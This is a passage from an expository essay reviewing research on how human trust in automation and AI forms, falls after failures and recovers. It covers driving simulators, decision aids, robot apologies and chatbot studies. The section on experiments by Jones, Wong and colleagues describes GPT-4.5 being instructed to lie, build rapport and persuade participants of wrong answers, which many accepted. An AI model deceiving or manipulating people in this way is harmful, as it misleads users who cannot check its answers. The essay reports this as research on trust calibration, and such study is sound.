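People may also come to a new machine believing that machines don't make mistakes when they work properly. Psychologists call this belief the perfect automation schema (a schema is a ready-made set of expectations about a type of thing) and have proposed that people who hold it lose more trust when a machine fails. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* presents a questionnaire with two parts, one for high expectations and one for all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all.

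The Beta model shows why the two parts matter separately. Suppose one clerk starts at $a=8$ and $b=2$, with trust of 0.80, and another expects near perfection and starts at $a=9.9$ and $b=0.1$, with trust of 0.99. The assistant's first draft is wrong, and the failure has a weight of 4. The first clerk's trust falls to 8/14, or 0.57, and the second's falls to 9.9/14, or 0.71. High expectations produced the bigger drop, but the second clerk still trusts the assistant more. Her trust falls below her colleague's only if she gives the same failure more weight. If she gives it a weight of 20, because she takes one error to mean that the assistant is broken, her trust falls to 9.9/30, or 0.33.

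Several respondents in the ChatGPT survey seem to have reacted in this way, including the one who became insecure about every earlier answer after a single example. Whether this reaction is a mistake depends on the machine. If a pocket calculator gets one sum wrong, its owner should throw it away, because the fault that produced one wrong answer will probably produce others. A language model that invents one reference may still be right most of the time. People who learned about machines from calculators may be applying a rule that works for calculators but not for language models.

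Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that past research supported the schema but more recent research contradicted it. One possible reason is that the public's image of machines has changed. Someone who has read for years about chatbots making things up may not expect perfection from them.

If high expectations set people up for disappointment, warning them about a system's limits should help. *The More You Know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) found that telling people about these limits before they used a driving simulator prevented the fall in trust that otherwise followed a malfunction. On the betting account, the warned drivers had already allowed for that failure.

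### Does early trust carry over into use?

In Miller and colleagues' experiment, trust before the robot's first approach correlated at 0.79 with trust after it and at 0.72 with trust after the second approach. Cui and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a 2008 study by Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen, whose participants used an automatic weapons detector. Those who initially trusted the detector more also trusted it more after the task and were more willing to use it. These findings suggest, but do not prove, that first impressions determine later trust.

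But something else could produce both the early and later trust ratings. How uncanny people found the robot correlated with trust at about −0.62 all three times. The robot's looks changed little between ratings, so people may have been judging the same face each time, without their first rating influencing the later ones. People who tend to give high ratings will also do so both before and after contact.

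Another study, *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (Tang, Lu and You, 2026), looked for a link between initial trust and behaviour and found none. Thirty male students with an average age of 19.8, none of whom had used driver assistance before, filled in a 12-item questionnaire about their trust in automation. In a driving simulator, they then drove with full automation, by hand, and with partial automation that they had to supervise, for 20 trials each. The researchers recorded how much the students looked at the instruments, how well they told real hazards from false alarms, and how quickly they braked, then calculated how far each student's results differed between full and partial automation. The correlations between these differences and initial trust were −0.03, −0.10 and 0.01.

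This is weaker evidence against early trust than it looks. Subtracting one condition from the other removes anything they have in common. If a student trusted automation so much that he monitored both systems less, the subtraction would show no difference, and his trust would seem to have no effect. A study of 30 people would also miss a true correlation of 0.3 about two times in three. And the students drove under the conditions in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the comparison.

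Tang and colleagues also found that students who trusted other people more tended to have lower initial trust in the system, with a correlation of −0.42. This is the opposite of what McKnight's first reason would suggest, if a readiness to trust people extends to machines. Students who trusted people more were also slower to brake under partial automation than when driving by hand. Tang and colleagues call this "social complacency" and think that such drivers treat the system as a teammate and leave the work to it, even while saying that they doubt it.

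That explanation came from an exploratory analysis and needs testing on new people. It also fits awkwardly with another of Tang and colleagues' results, that more neurotic students reported more trust in others. They take this as a sign that neurotic people are socially wary, but the correlation seems to show the reverse. Their study does at least give a reason to measure propensity to trust machines directly rather than infer it from trust in people.

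### Attitudes that the question creates

All of these studies measured initial trust with questionnaires, which can create an attitude that wasn't there before. People asked how much they trust a car that doesn't exist will probably tick a box, but their answer may be a guess made on the spot.

Cui and colleagues' surveys suggest that some apparent distrust of a brand's automated car may be a lack of opinion about the brand. Drivers in the first survey gave the least trusted brand's automated car an average trust rating of 3.08, which looks like mild distrust. But when the other 103 drivers could each write up to five words about that brand, they produced only 49 usable words out of a possible 515. Many of them may have had no view of the brand to carry over to its car. Part of the shortfall was surely laziness, since even the most trusted brand got only 163 words.

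The word "initial" is open to similar doubt. People rated TIAGo after it had shown what it could do, so their ratings drew on some performance cues. Participants rated their trust in GPT-3 only after the conversation, so nobody knows how far the groups differed before it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues did establish that information beforehand can change trust after use, because the groups differed only in what they had heard.

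### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would keep their method of giving different people different information and add controls that the other studies lack. Researchers would measure people's propensity to trust weeks earlier, so that mood on the day couldn't affect both scores. They would then randomly assign people to be told that an assistant had a good or bad record, a trusted or unknown maker, or caring or purely commercial aims. Half of each group would rate their trust before starting, and the other half would go straight to work. If the information affected later trust only among people who had given a rating first, being asked for that rating would account for much of the effect.

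Everyone would then use the same assistant for perhaps a hundred tasks, with real money at stake, and could pay a small fee to check each answer. Their checks would show how much they relied on the assistant, without anyone asking them. Some groups would get a reliable version and others an unreliable one. If trust at the end depended only on reliability, initial trust would matter for the first few uses and little after that. Walker, Forster and colleagues find in *Trust in automated vehicles* that experience plays a vital role in calibrating trust, so the effect of initial trust seems likely to fade somewhat.

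Using several kinds of information can also help show why early differences in trust last. If a good record, a famous maker and caring aims raise initial trust by different amounts, and later trust differs in the same proportions, then early trust itself probably carries over. If only the record has a lasting effect, people are more likely to be remembering a useful fact.

Researchers studying a chatbot would need one more comparison, because users' expectations change how they talk to it and therefore what it writes. One group would talk to it freely, and another would read the same replies regardless of what they had heard beforehand. If an effect appeared only in the free conversations, it would come from how people treat the chatbot, not from how they judge it.

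Such an experiment would need about 150 people in each group, compared with just over 50 in the study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between the caring-motives and no-motives groups for GPT-3, which was 0.54 points, or about a third of the typical spread between people.

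## How trust changes with use

Each draft gives the clerk some evidence about her assistant, and each trip gives the driver some evidence about the car. The trust people build from this evidence is dynamic learned trust, the last of Kraus's stages. It may not change as much as the evidence warrants. To find out whether it does, researchers ask people to rate their trust repeatedly while they use a machine that sometimes fails.

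### Faith first or faith last

Bonnie Muir proposed in 1994 that trust in a machine develops in the same order as trust between people in lasting relationships. A user first finds the machine predictable, meaning that it does the same thing in the same situation. She then judges the machine as a whole to be dependable. Finally, she develops faith that it will cope with situations in which she has never seen it work. A driver might notice that her car always brakes at the same distance from a lorry, decide after some weeks that the car is reliable, and eventually expect it to cope in fog.

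Muir and Neville Moray tested the proposal in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), in which people ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and rated their trust in its automation. Overall trust was associated at first with faith, later with dependability, and only at the end with predictability, the reverse of the proposed order. This fit the sociological account of trust, since someone who has seen almost nothing of a machine has little except faith to go on. Researchers cited the result for more than twenty years, but Jieun Lee repeated the experiment in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) and found neither order.

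Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba had to heat raw milk to between 70 and 85 degrees. Hotter milk burned, and cooler milk was recirculated. They could set the pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. The results cover nine students, because three lost control of the level in the main vat and crashed the plant. After the students first used the automatic pump, their ratings of its dependability accounted for 90% of the differences in their overall trust, compared with 45% for faith and 42% for predictability. Dependability was also the best predictor after the first training session (92%), after the last one (86%) and in the main experiment (90%). In a further replication with engineering students, dependability again predicted trust best at the start and at most later points.

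The questionnaire may explain much of this. The dependability question was how far one could count on the pump to do its job, and the overall trust question was how far one trusted it. Those are nearly the same question, so it isn't surprising that nine people answered both in nearly the same way. The replication weakens the evidence for Muir and Moray's order without giving much evidence for a new one. It is doubtful whether trust passes through such distinct stages at all.

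Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's output. Similarly, the students in Jieun Lee's experiment trusted the pump less when its display fluctuated at random than when the display was accurate (75 against 83 out of 100). Their trust did not clearly change when the pump delivered 10% more than they had asked for, although they scored worse than with a pump that varied at random. With nine people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust. Still, people in both experiments seem to have judged the machine partly by how it appeared to behave, not only by its results. That can be sensible, because a flickering gauge may be an early sign of a fault.

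### A fault after a long run of good service

John Lee and Moray based their 1992 equation for trust on a study in which people ran a plant with two pumps and a heater, controlling each by hand or automatically. A pump failed to respond accurately on trial 26 and again on trial 40. Yang, Schemanske and Searle report in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) that over the 60 trials, trust ratings rose a little while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

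In Lee and Moray's equation, trust carries over from one trial to the next, so a fault still affects trust after the plant has returned to normal. Suppose that 80% of trust carries over each time (an invented figure) and that a fault lowers trust by 2 points out of 10. Ignoring the equation's other terms, the loss is 1.6 points on the next trial, 1.3 on the second and about 1 on the third. John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that both temporary and continuous faults had effects of this kind over several trials.

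When the fault was continuous, trust began to recover while the pump was still faulty, although according to Jieun Lee trust didn't return to its former level. Operators who have learned that a pump always delivers too little can allow for it, so the fault does them less harm. Lee and See define trust in terms of help with one's goals, so by their definition a pump that is always wrong by the same amount can deserve more trust than one that is wrong unpredictably.

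### What one success or one failure does

The operators in Lee and Moray's study saw faults so rarely that each one must have surprised them, which might be why their trust fell so far. Yang and colleagues studied frequent failures and measured trust after every event.

In one study, 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each and then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and picked the one they thought they had seen before. A decision aid then recommended one of the two. They made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid on a slider from no trust to complete trust, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not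 how often it erred.

| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

The other two combinations, in which someone ignored an aid that agreed with her, almost never occurred. Trust changed much more after the aid failed than after it succeeded. For example, when a person's first and final choices were both right, wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 points and right advice raised it by 1.2.

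The same error also lowered trust more when it did harm. When the aid contradicted a person's correct answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if she switched to its answer and by 3.7 if she kept her own. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its outcome. On the betting account, this counts the harm twice, once in $L$ and once in $p$. A driver whose car drifts out of its lane on an empty road learns as much about the car as she would in heavy traffic, but she will probably lose less trust in it.

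Part of the gap may arise because someone who gives up a correct answer on the aid's advice probably trusts the aid more at that moment than someone who overrules it, so the first person's trust has further to fall. Yang and colleagues compared the raw changes, so their figures can't separate the two explanations. They found no such bias for successes. Correct advice raised trust by 1.6 points when people ignored it and got the answer wrong, and by 1.9 points when they followed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

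Trust also depended on how well people did by themselves. Right advice raised trust more when the person had first chosen wrongly (1.9 points) than when she had chosen correctly (1.2). Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when she had been right, but that difference was less certain. Yang and colleagues count this as a bias too, the contrast effect, in which one judgement affects the next. It looks more reasonable than outcome bias. A picture that someone gets wrong is probably a hard one, so an aid that gets it right has shown more ability, and an aid helps its user only if it is sometimes right when she is wrong.

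### How lopsided should trust be?

In the Beta model, once a clerk's trust is high, a bad draft lowers it more than a good draft raises it, even if she weighs failures and successes equally. The size of the losses in trust therefore doesn't show that people overreact to failure.

Suppose someone's trust has settled at the right level for an aid that is correct 80% of the time. In ten trials, about eight successes raise her trust and two failures lower it. Her trust stays at that level only if each failure lowers it four times as much as each success raises it. The ratio has to be nine to one for an aid that is correct 90% of the time, and about 2.3 to one at 70%.

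On a simple average of the changes in the table, participants' trust fell 4.3 points when the aid was wrong and rose 1.6 points when it was right, a ratio of about 2.7 to one. At those rates, trust would hold steady for an aid that was right about 73% of the time, fall for a worse one and climb for a better one. The results roughly fit this pattern, with average trust after the last trial at 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

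By this calculation, people with the most reliable aid reacted too little to its failures, or too much to its successes, for their trust to settle at the right level. As the aid became more reliable, a perfect learner's trust would fall more after a failure relative to how much it rose after a success. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes, but with 75 people split into three groups, they could have missed one.

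It is harder to tell whether the final trust levels were right. Participants gave an aid that was right 90% of the time 82 on the slider, which looks slightly too low, but they weren't asked for a percentage. With two pictures to choose from, an aid that guessed at random would be right 50% of the time but deserve no trust. The ratings also depended on the questionnaire. The people who gave the best aid 82 on the slider gave it averages of 65 and 72 on two longer questionnaires a few minutes later. Participants put the three aids in the correct order, but these ratings aren't enough to tell whether they trusted any of them too much.

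People who scored 10 points higher on a propensity-to-trust questionnaire before the experiment trusted the aid about 4.5 points more at the end, while an aid that was 10 percentage points more reliable was trusted about 13 points more. Propensity had no measurable effect on how much trust changed after each trial. It probably affected how much people trusted the aid at the start, and 40 trials were too few to erase the difference.

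### A car that pulls over

Kraus and colleagues found in one of two driving simulator experiments that a warning in advance prevents a loss of trust. Participants played a game on a tablet while their simulated car drove and overtook by itself on a motorway. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every overtaking manoeuvre.

In the earlier experiment, with 31 people, average trust was 4.59 before any contact with the car and 4.96 after a practice drive. Halfway through the main drive, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them: it gave a signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. A later experiment with 47 people added a warning for half of them. They were told that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and they tried out an emergency stop during practice. The others were told only that the car would go into a safe mode if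 it malfunctioned.

| Group | People | Before the malfunction | Just after | One manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31-person study, malfunction | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| 31-person study, no malfunction | 15 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| 47-person study, malfunction, no warning | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| 47-person study, malfunction, warning | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| 47-person study, no malfunction, no warning | 13 | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
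| 47-person study, no malfunction, warning | 11 | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

In both studies, trust dropped after an unexplained malfunction and returned to about its earlier level one manoeuvre later. The questionnaire may account for a little of the drop. Participants answered only five questions, all about trust, before the malfunction and again one manoeuvre after it. Just after the malfunction, they answered seven about trust and several more about the car's reliability and competence. Two of the groups whose cars never malfunctioned also gave slightly lower ratings at the time of the longer questionnaire. Kraus and colleagues suspect that the extra questions made people more critical.

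In the 47-person study, the dip in trust was statistically significant only for the unwarned drivers, and this is the evidence that the warning worked. But Kraus and colleagues tested each group separately and did not report a direct comparison of the two groups that had a malfunction. In a rough comparison using the published figures, the dip was 0.45 points for the unwarned drivers and 0.12 for the warned ones, measured against the average of the ratings before and after it. With so few people and so much variation between them, a difference that large would occur about one time in eight even if warnings had no effect.

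A warning may well still help, and people who heard one did not trust the car noticeably less when they set off. If it does help, the explanation probably matters more than the practice. Everyone in the 31-person study had already experienced an unexplained malfunction during practice, and trust still fell when another occurred.

The malfunction was also very mild. Nobody could get hurt in the simulator, and a driver could reasonably take the controlled stop as a sign that the car's safety system works. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about trust after a car has steered into a barrier.

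The drivers in the 31-person study reacted just as strongly to takeover requests that weren't caused by a fault. Twice, the car reached the limit of what it was designed to handle and asked the driver to take over. After the first request, trust dipped and recovered. After the second, near the end of the drive, it fell from 5.72 to 5.12 among drivers who had seen no malfunction and was 5.02 at the last rating. In the other group, it fell from 5.99 to 5.80 and then to 5.50. These drivers may have learned correctly that they would have to take over more often than they had thought. Or their trust may have recovered after the experiment ended.

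Larger studies confirm that trust falls, but not that it recovers. Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, cite a simulator study by Mishler and Chen in which the trust of 122 drivers fell after take-over requests and malfunctions. In their own online experiment, 324 participants used a simulated smart home that sometimes acted against them, for example by switching off a light they had just switched on. Such conflicts lowered trust more when the home acted by itself than when it left more of the decisions to the user. Participants rated their trust after a first encounter, so the experiment couldn't show how it changed later.

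### Lost quickly and regained quickly

Researchers say both that people lose trust faster than they gain it and that trust recovers quickly. Both can be true, because the first claim compares single events and the second concerns recovery over time. In the picture experiment, one failure lowered trust about as much as three successes raised it. A reliable machine will usually produce three successes in the next three or four trials. A clerk who gets ten drafts a day could regain the lost trust in a morning, while a driver who uses motorway automation only on her annual holiday might need several trips. If the machine fails every second time, neither of them will regain it.

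The drivers in Kraus and colleagues' 31-person study regained trust faster than this arithmetic suggests. In the group that had a malfunction, trust rose by 0.65 points over the three manoeuvres after the practice drive. It fell by 0.63 points after the malfunction, then recovered fully after a single manoeuvre. This quick recovery is hard to reconcile with the Beta model, in which each new success raises trust less as the record grows longer. Perhaps people treated the malfunction as an exception once the car behaved normally again.

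"Recovery" can also mean either that trust returns to its level before the failure or that it reaches the level it would have reached without the failure. The second standard is harder to meet because trust was still rising in most of these groups. Kraus and colleagues did compare the groups at the end of the drive and found no significant difference. They concluded that one malfunction does no permanent damage to trust.

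The two studies' samples were too small to show that trust recovers after a malfunction. In the 31-person study, drivers who had a malfunction finished 0.27 points above those who had none, but the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.45 below to 1 point above. In the 47-person study, unwarned drivers who had a malfunction finished 0.26 points below their counterparts, and the true gap could have been nearly a full point. The malfunction had initially lowered trust by only about half a point, so all of that loss might have lasted.

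### Apologies, explanations and promises

Designers can program a machine to say something after it fails, though none of the cars in these experiments apologised. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compares four replies from a robot that has delivered something to the wrong place. The robot can explain briefly that it mixed up the room numbers, or explain at length that a smudge on its cameras caused the error and that staff have cleaned the lens. It can also apologise and promise not to repeat the mistake, or deny the mistake and blame the information it received.

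In the long explanation, the robot says that somebody has removed the cause of the error. If that is true, a bettor should expect fewer errors. The apology and promise don't include this information. On the moral account, an apology matters because it acknowledges an obligation, but the robot has nothing to lose by breaking its promise. The long explanation also includes a promise that the error won't recur, so if it restored more trust than the short explanation did, the reason could be the detail, the repair or the promise.

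*When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results when systems used apologies, denials, promises and explanations to repair trust after an error. The results may differ partly because people attribute errors to different causes. Sebo and colleagues found that an apology can help when people attribute a robot's error to a lack of competence. Bai and Chen found that explanations worked best when they blamed outside factors and worst when they pointed to a lack of integrity.

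In other experiments, people trusted a robot more when it apologised and accepted responsibility than when it denied the fault, and a denial was sometimes worse than no reply (*WSM-Aware HRI*, 2026). This can be consistent with Bai and Chen's result, because a robot that blames a wet floor for its slip still admits that something went wrong, while a robot that denies making a mistake does not.

Every kind of reply a robot gives after a failure becomes less effective with repetition. When Esterwood and Robert had a robot fail several times, none of the four trust-repair strategies they tested fully restored trust. *When Robots Say No* adds that the next failure may have come before trust had time to recover. *WSM-Aware HRI* also reports that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect when repeated, and that trust falls more sharply after a broken promise than after a failure that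 follows a simpler reply. This is unsurprising, since a robot's first "it won't happen again" could be true, but by the third there is a good deal of evidence against it. A promise also raises expectations, which makes the next failure more surprising.

The timing of trust repair may also matter. In a simulated emergency described in *When Robots Say No*, fewer people followed a robot out of a building if it had tried to repair their trust after its error rather than during it.

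Few of these results show how much an apology itself restores trust. In the simulated cars, trust recovered within one manoeuvre without any apology, so a rise in trust after an apology is weak evidence that the apology worked unless a comparison group sees the same failure and receives no apology. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies by chatbots, had no such group. Its participants broadly preferred apologies that explained the error, but those apologies may not be the most effective at restoring trust.

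### How long a loss lasts

Most trust-repair experiments are also too short to show whether a loss of trust lasts. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026) describes a typical plan. People will sort boxes online with a simulated robot, see it make an error, read either an ordinary or a joking apology, and then rate their trust. If the joking apology raises the rating, the study will not show whether the effect lasts as people keep working with the robot.

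The two best-known kinds of model differ widely in how long they predict a fault will affect trust. In an equation like Lee and Moray's, the effect of a fault shrinks by a fixed share on every trial. If 80% of the loss carries over each time, about a tenth of it is left after ten good trials. In the Beta model, a failure never leaves the record, and later successes only dilute it. The clerk in the earlier example, whose trust fell from 0.87 to 0.68 after one bad draft, would still have about 70% of that loss after ten more good drafts, compared with a colleague who had seen the same drafts without the bad one.

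Researchers could therefore distinguish the models by comparing ratings over ten or twenty trials after a failure with those of a randomly chosen group that used the same machine without the failure. Kraus and colleagues would have needed about ten times as many people in each group to detect a lasting loss half the size of the drop in the 31-person study. Some groups should also lose real money when the machine fails, because outcome bias suggests that the effect of harmless failures on trust fades faster. Others should stop using the machine for a month after it fails and then rate it again, to show whether trust recovers with time alone or only with new successes.

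All the experiments on recovery also required participants to keep using the machine, or at least to keep working while it was in front of them. Outside the laboratory, a driver can switch the system off after one bad experience and never turn it on again, and so miss the uneventful trips that might have restored her trust. To find out how long such losses of trust last, researchers would have to let participants stop using the machine and keep asking those who stop how much they trust it.

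## Whether people learn how far to trust conversational AI

If people update their trust based on results, as the betting account holds, then learning how far to trust a chatbot depends largely on finding out whether its answers were right. Operators of the simulated milk plant could see when a pump malfunctioned because the milk burned, and people who picked out pictures with a decision aid learned after every trial whether its advice had been right. Someone who asks a chatbot why her tomato plants are dying gets a fluent answer whether or not it names the real cause, and she may never find out whether it was right.

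### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, registering their hypotheses before each one. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and said how sure they were. One question asked whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the pool. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight of water in the canoe but only its own volume on the bottom. In a trial run, 19% of students got this right. Participants got about half of all the questions right, no better than guessing.

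Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", for up to five minutes per question. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. Jones and colleagues told it which answer to argue for, allowed it to lie and asked it to build rapport. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people adopted its answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

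| Last question | Form of advice | Feedback | People | Adviser right every time before | Right half the time | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one they were least sure of | Conversation | Yes | 123 | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| The one they were least sure of | Conversation | No | 128 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| A right answer they were very sure of | Conversation | Yes | 106 | 67% | not tested | 21% |
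| A right answer they were very sure of | Conversation | No | 97 | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| A right answer they were very sure of | One-line hint | Yes | 103 | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| A right answer they were very sure of | One-line hint | No | 114 | 19% | not tested | 16% |

With feedback, people learned to tell the assistants apart. When they were very sure of their answer, 67% followed the assistant that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38% followed the accurate assistant and 48% the inaccurate one. A gap of that size among 97 people could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advice, but it does suggest that four conversations without feedback didn't teach them which assistant to trust.

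The design made learning without feedback very hard. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant had been confidently right about two and confidently wrong about two. An assistant that was always right would therefore agree with a participant twice and disagree twice, and so would one that was always wrong. Participants could tell them apart only by the quality of their arguments. In daily life, people are probably right more often than wrong about things they feel sure of, which would give them some reason to doubt a chatbot that kept contradicting them.

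The 67% reflects a sensible bet on the assistant rather than overtrust, even though the assistant was wrong on the last question and the participants had been sure of the right answer. By then, they had seen the assistant get all four earlier questions right, and had themselves been right about only two of them. They also had little reason to rely on feeling sure, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* were in a similar position, having learned to trust their receiver before it failed.

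The other error, following an assistant that has just been wrong, is harder to excuse. Among people who were unsure of their answer and had just watched the assistant get four questions wrong, 61% still followed it, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance. Yet they rated their willingness to follow its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. Their trust had fallen further than their reliance, perhaps because they based their trust on the assistant's record but decided whether to follow its last answer by the argument it gave.

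In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied heavily on language models from the start. They conclude that trust starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. Good results probably do raise trust, but it has little room to rise. In the fourth experiment, when the model disagreed with people in their first conversation, it persuaded 83% of them. In the first experiment, students whose assistant was always wrong followed it less over the four early conversations, from 56% to 35% of the time when it disagreed with them. Students whose assistant was always right followed it more, from 80% to 95%. The planned test for such a rise, in the fourth experiment, found nothing reliable (83% to 90%), but an unplanned comparison that better matched how often the advice was true found a rise from 74% to 90%.

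### Hints and human advisers

Instead of having a conversation, some participants saw a one-line hint, such as "The correct answer is" followed by the answer. Hints changed far fewer minds than conversations did (17% against 42% on the last question), but a good record made both more persuasive. With feedback, 25% followed hints from a source that had always been right, compared with 6% for one that had always been wrong.

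This fits the betting account well. People don't build rapport with a one-line hint, so those who read one must have learned how good a signal it was. Conversation seems to persuade people further, whether or not the advice has a good record. On a second measure, how far people's confidence moved, the record mattered a little more in conversations than with hints, but the difference was only just beyond what chance would produce.

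The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers. The participants were 386 American adults recruited online, of whom 263 made decisions and the rest gave advice. All the decision makers received feedback. The model was GPT-5, because OpenAI had withdrawn its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Across all five conversations, 83% of final answers were the one the adviser argued for when the adviser was the model, compared with 65% when it was a human. On the last question, the model persuaded people 90% of the time if its record was perfect and 55% if it was mixed. For human advisers, the rates were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

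This result is better evidence of how well language models argue than of whether people trust machines more than people, so it has no clear connection to the Boston students who demanded better odds from a stranger than from a lottery. Jones and colleagues called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", and 53% of the people who talked to a human thought they were talking to an AI. They were persuaded about as often as those who guessed correctly. The advice itself differed. The model's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, while people used it in 13%. The human advisers also had to defend answers picked at random, which contradicted their own beliefs about half the time. A human adviser who was right but explained the answer badly may have got little credit.

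### Noticing errors but still following

People without feedback could partly tell true claims from false ones. In the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them in the early conversations, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. But people who had resisted several false claims were no warier of the assistant on the last question. Similarly, in the second experiment, participants without feedback said afterwards that the always-wrong assistant had made more errors than the always-right one, but they had followed both equally often.

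Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In terms of the Beta model, an unconfirmed failure seems to carry almost no weight.

Resistance also depended on confidence. In an estimate from all four experiments together, someone who was 90% sure of her answer was about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true claim than a false one, while someone who was 50% sure was about 1 point more likely. Most people ask chatbots about things they don't already know, so this protection is weakest for the questions they usually ask. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were as easy to persuade as others, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

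Even when participants learned that the assistant had been wrong, they couldn't tell why. They thought accidental mistakes were about as likely as someone having told it to mislead them. The difference matters to a bettor because accidental errors should be scattered, whereas an adviser with other aims will be wrong where errors hurt the bettor most.

These experiments have several limits. The participants in the first three were students at one American university with an average age of about 21, and nobody earned anything for a right answer, so they had little reason to argue back. All five conversations took place in one sitting. The fourth experiment had no group without feedback, so only the student experiments support the central finding. The assistant was also instructed to lie. An ordinary chatbot's errors should be harder to learn from because they are mixed in with many correct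 answers, but easier to expose because the chatbot isn't trying to defend them at all costs.

### Trust during a writing session

Many tasks people use chatbots for have no correct answer. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) gave 302 native English speakers, all of whom had used a language model within the past month, 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay with the help of GPT-4.1. Before each new request to the model, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to support them and how confident they were that they could do the task alone. The second rating measures self-efficacy, or belief in one's own ability.

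Trust rose by about 0.11 points with each exchange, and self-efficacy fell by about 0.12. Participants made between four and five requests on average, so each rating moved by roughly half a point over the session. Self-efficacy fell less among people who trusted the model more. By the end, trust had risen by at least two points for 47 people and fallen by at least that much for three.

Park and colleagues report that trust grew mainly among people who started with little of it. This is partly because they counted only rises of at least two points on a seven-point scale, which is impossible for anyone who starts at 6 or 7. The people they classed as stable began at 5.96 on average. As in the experiments with the adviser, most people trusted the model from the start.

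The researchers did not compare trust with the quality of the model's help, so the study can't show whether the rise in trust was justified. They suspect that writers judge a suggestion by its fluency and count every polished reply as a success. If so, trust will rise with use for any system that writes well, even one that invents facts. The writers got no feedback on the quality of their essays while they worked, although the best tenth earned a bonus.

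The fall in self-efficacy may matter as much as the rise in trust. It was largest among people who kept asking the model to edit their text, while those who lost confidence and then recovered it asked for comments on their work more often. If people resist false claims mainly when they feel confident, a session that lowers their confidence may also make them less able to resist such claims. This is a guess, since confidence in writing an essay isn't the same as confidence in a physics answer. The ratings may also have changed what they measured, because 19% of participants said the ratings distracted them or made them more careful.

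### Four weeks with a companion

An AI companion is a chatbot, such as Replika, that people use for friendship or romance. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had one to chat once a week with a plain chatbot they had built on GPT-4.1. After each session, participants answered questions about it that they had earlier answered about their own companion. The questions covered, among other things, how safe the chatbot felt, how far it seemed able to think and act, and how attached people were to it, but none measured trust itself.

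In the first week, people rated the new chatbot much as they rated their own companion, with attachment only 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale. The gap grew to 0.8 in the second week and shrank to 0.2 by the fourth, and most of the other measures followed the same pattern. The first week's ratings probably reflected mostly what people thought of their own companion, since those who thought highly of it also thought highly of the new one. People initially trusted the new chatbot based on its category, as the theory of new colleagues describes, then were disappointed before their ratings recovered.

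Hwang and colleagues interpret the recovery as the growth of a relationship. That may be right, but 26 of the 110 participants had dropped out by the fourth week, and those who liked the chatbot least had the most reason to leave. At the end, the chatbot still scored clearly below participants' own companions on 8 of the 22 measures, including the sense of friendship. The sense of safety hardly changed throughout. It isn't clear what accuracy would mean for a companion, so users have little basis for adjusting their trust except how the conversations feel.

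### What moves trust apart from accuracy

A chatbot's makers can change how it talks without changing how often it is right. If people base their trust on how a chatbot talks, they will trust some systems too much and others too little, however closely they pay attention.

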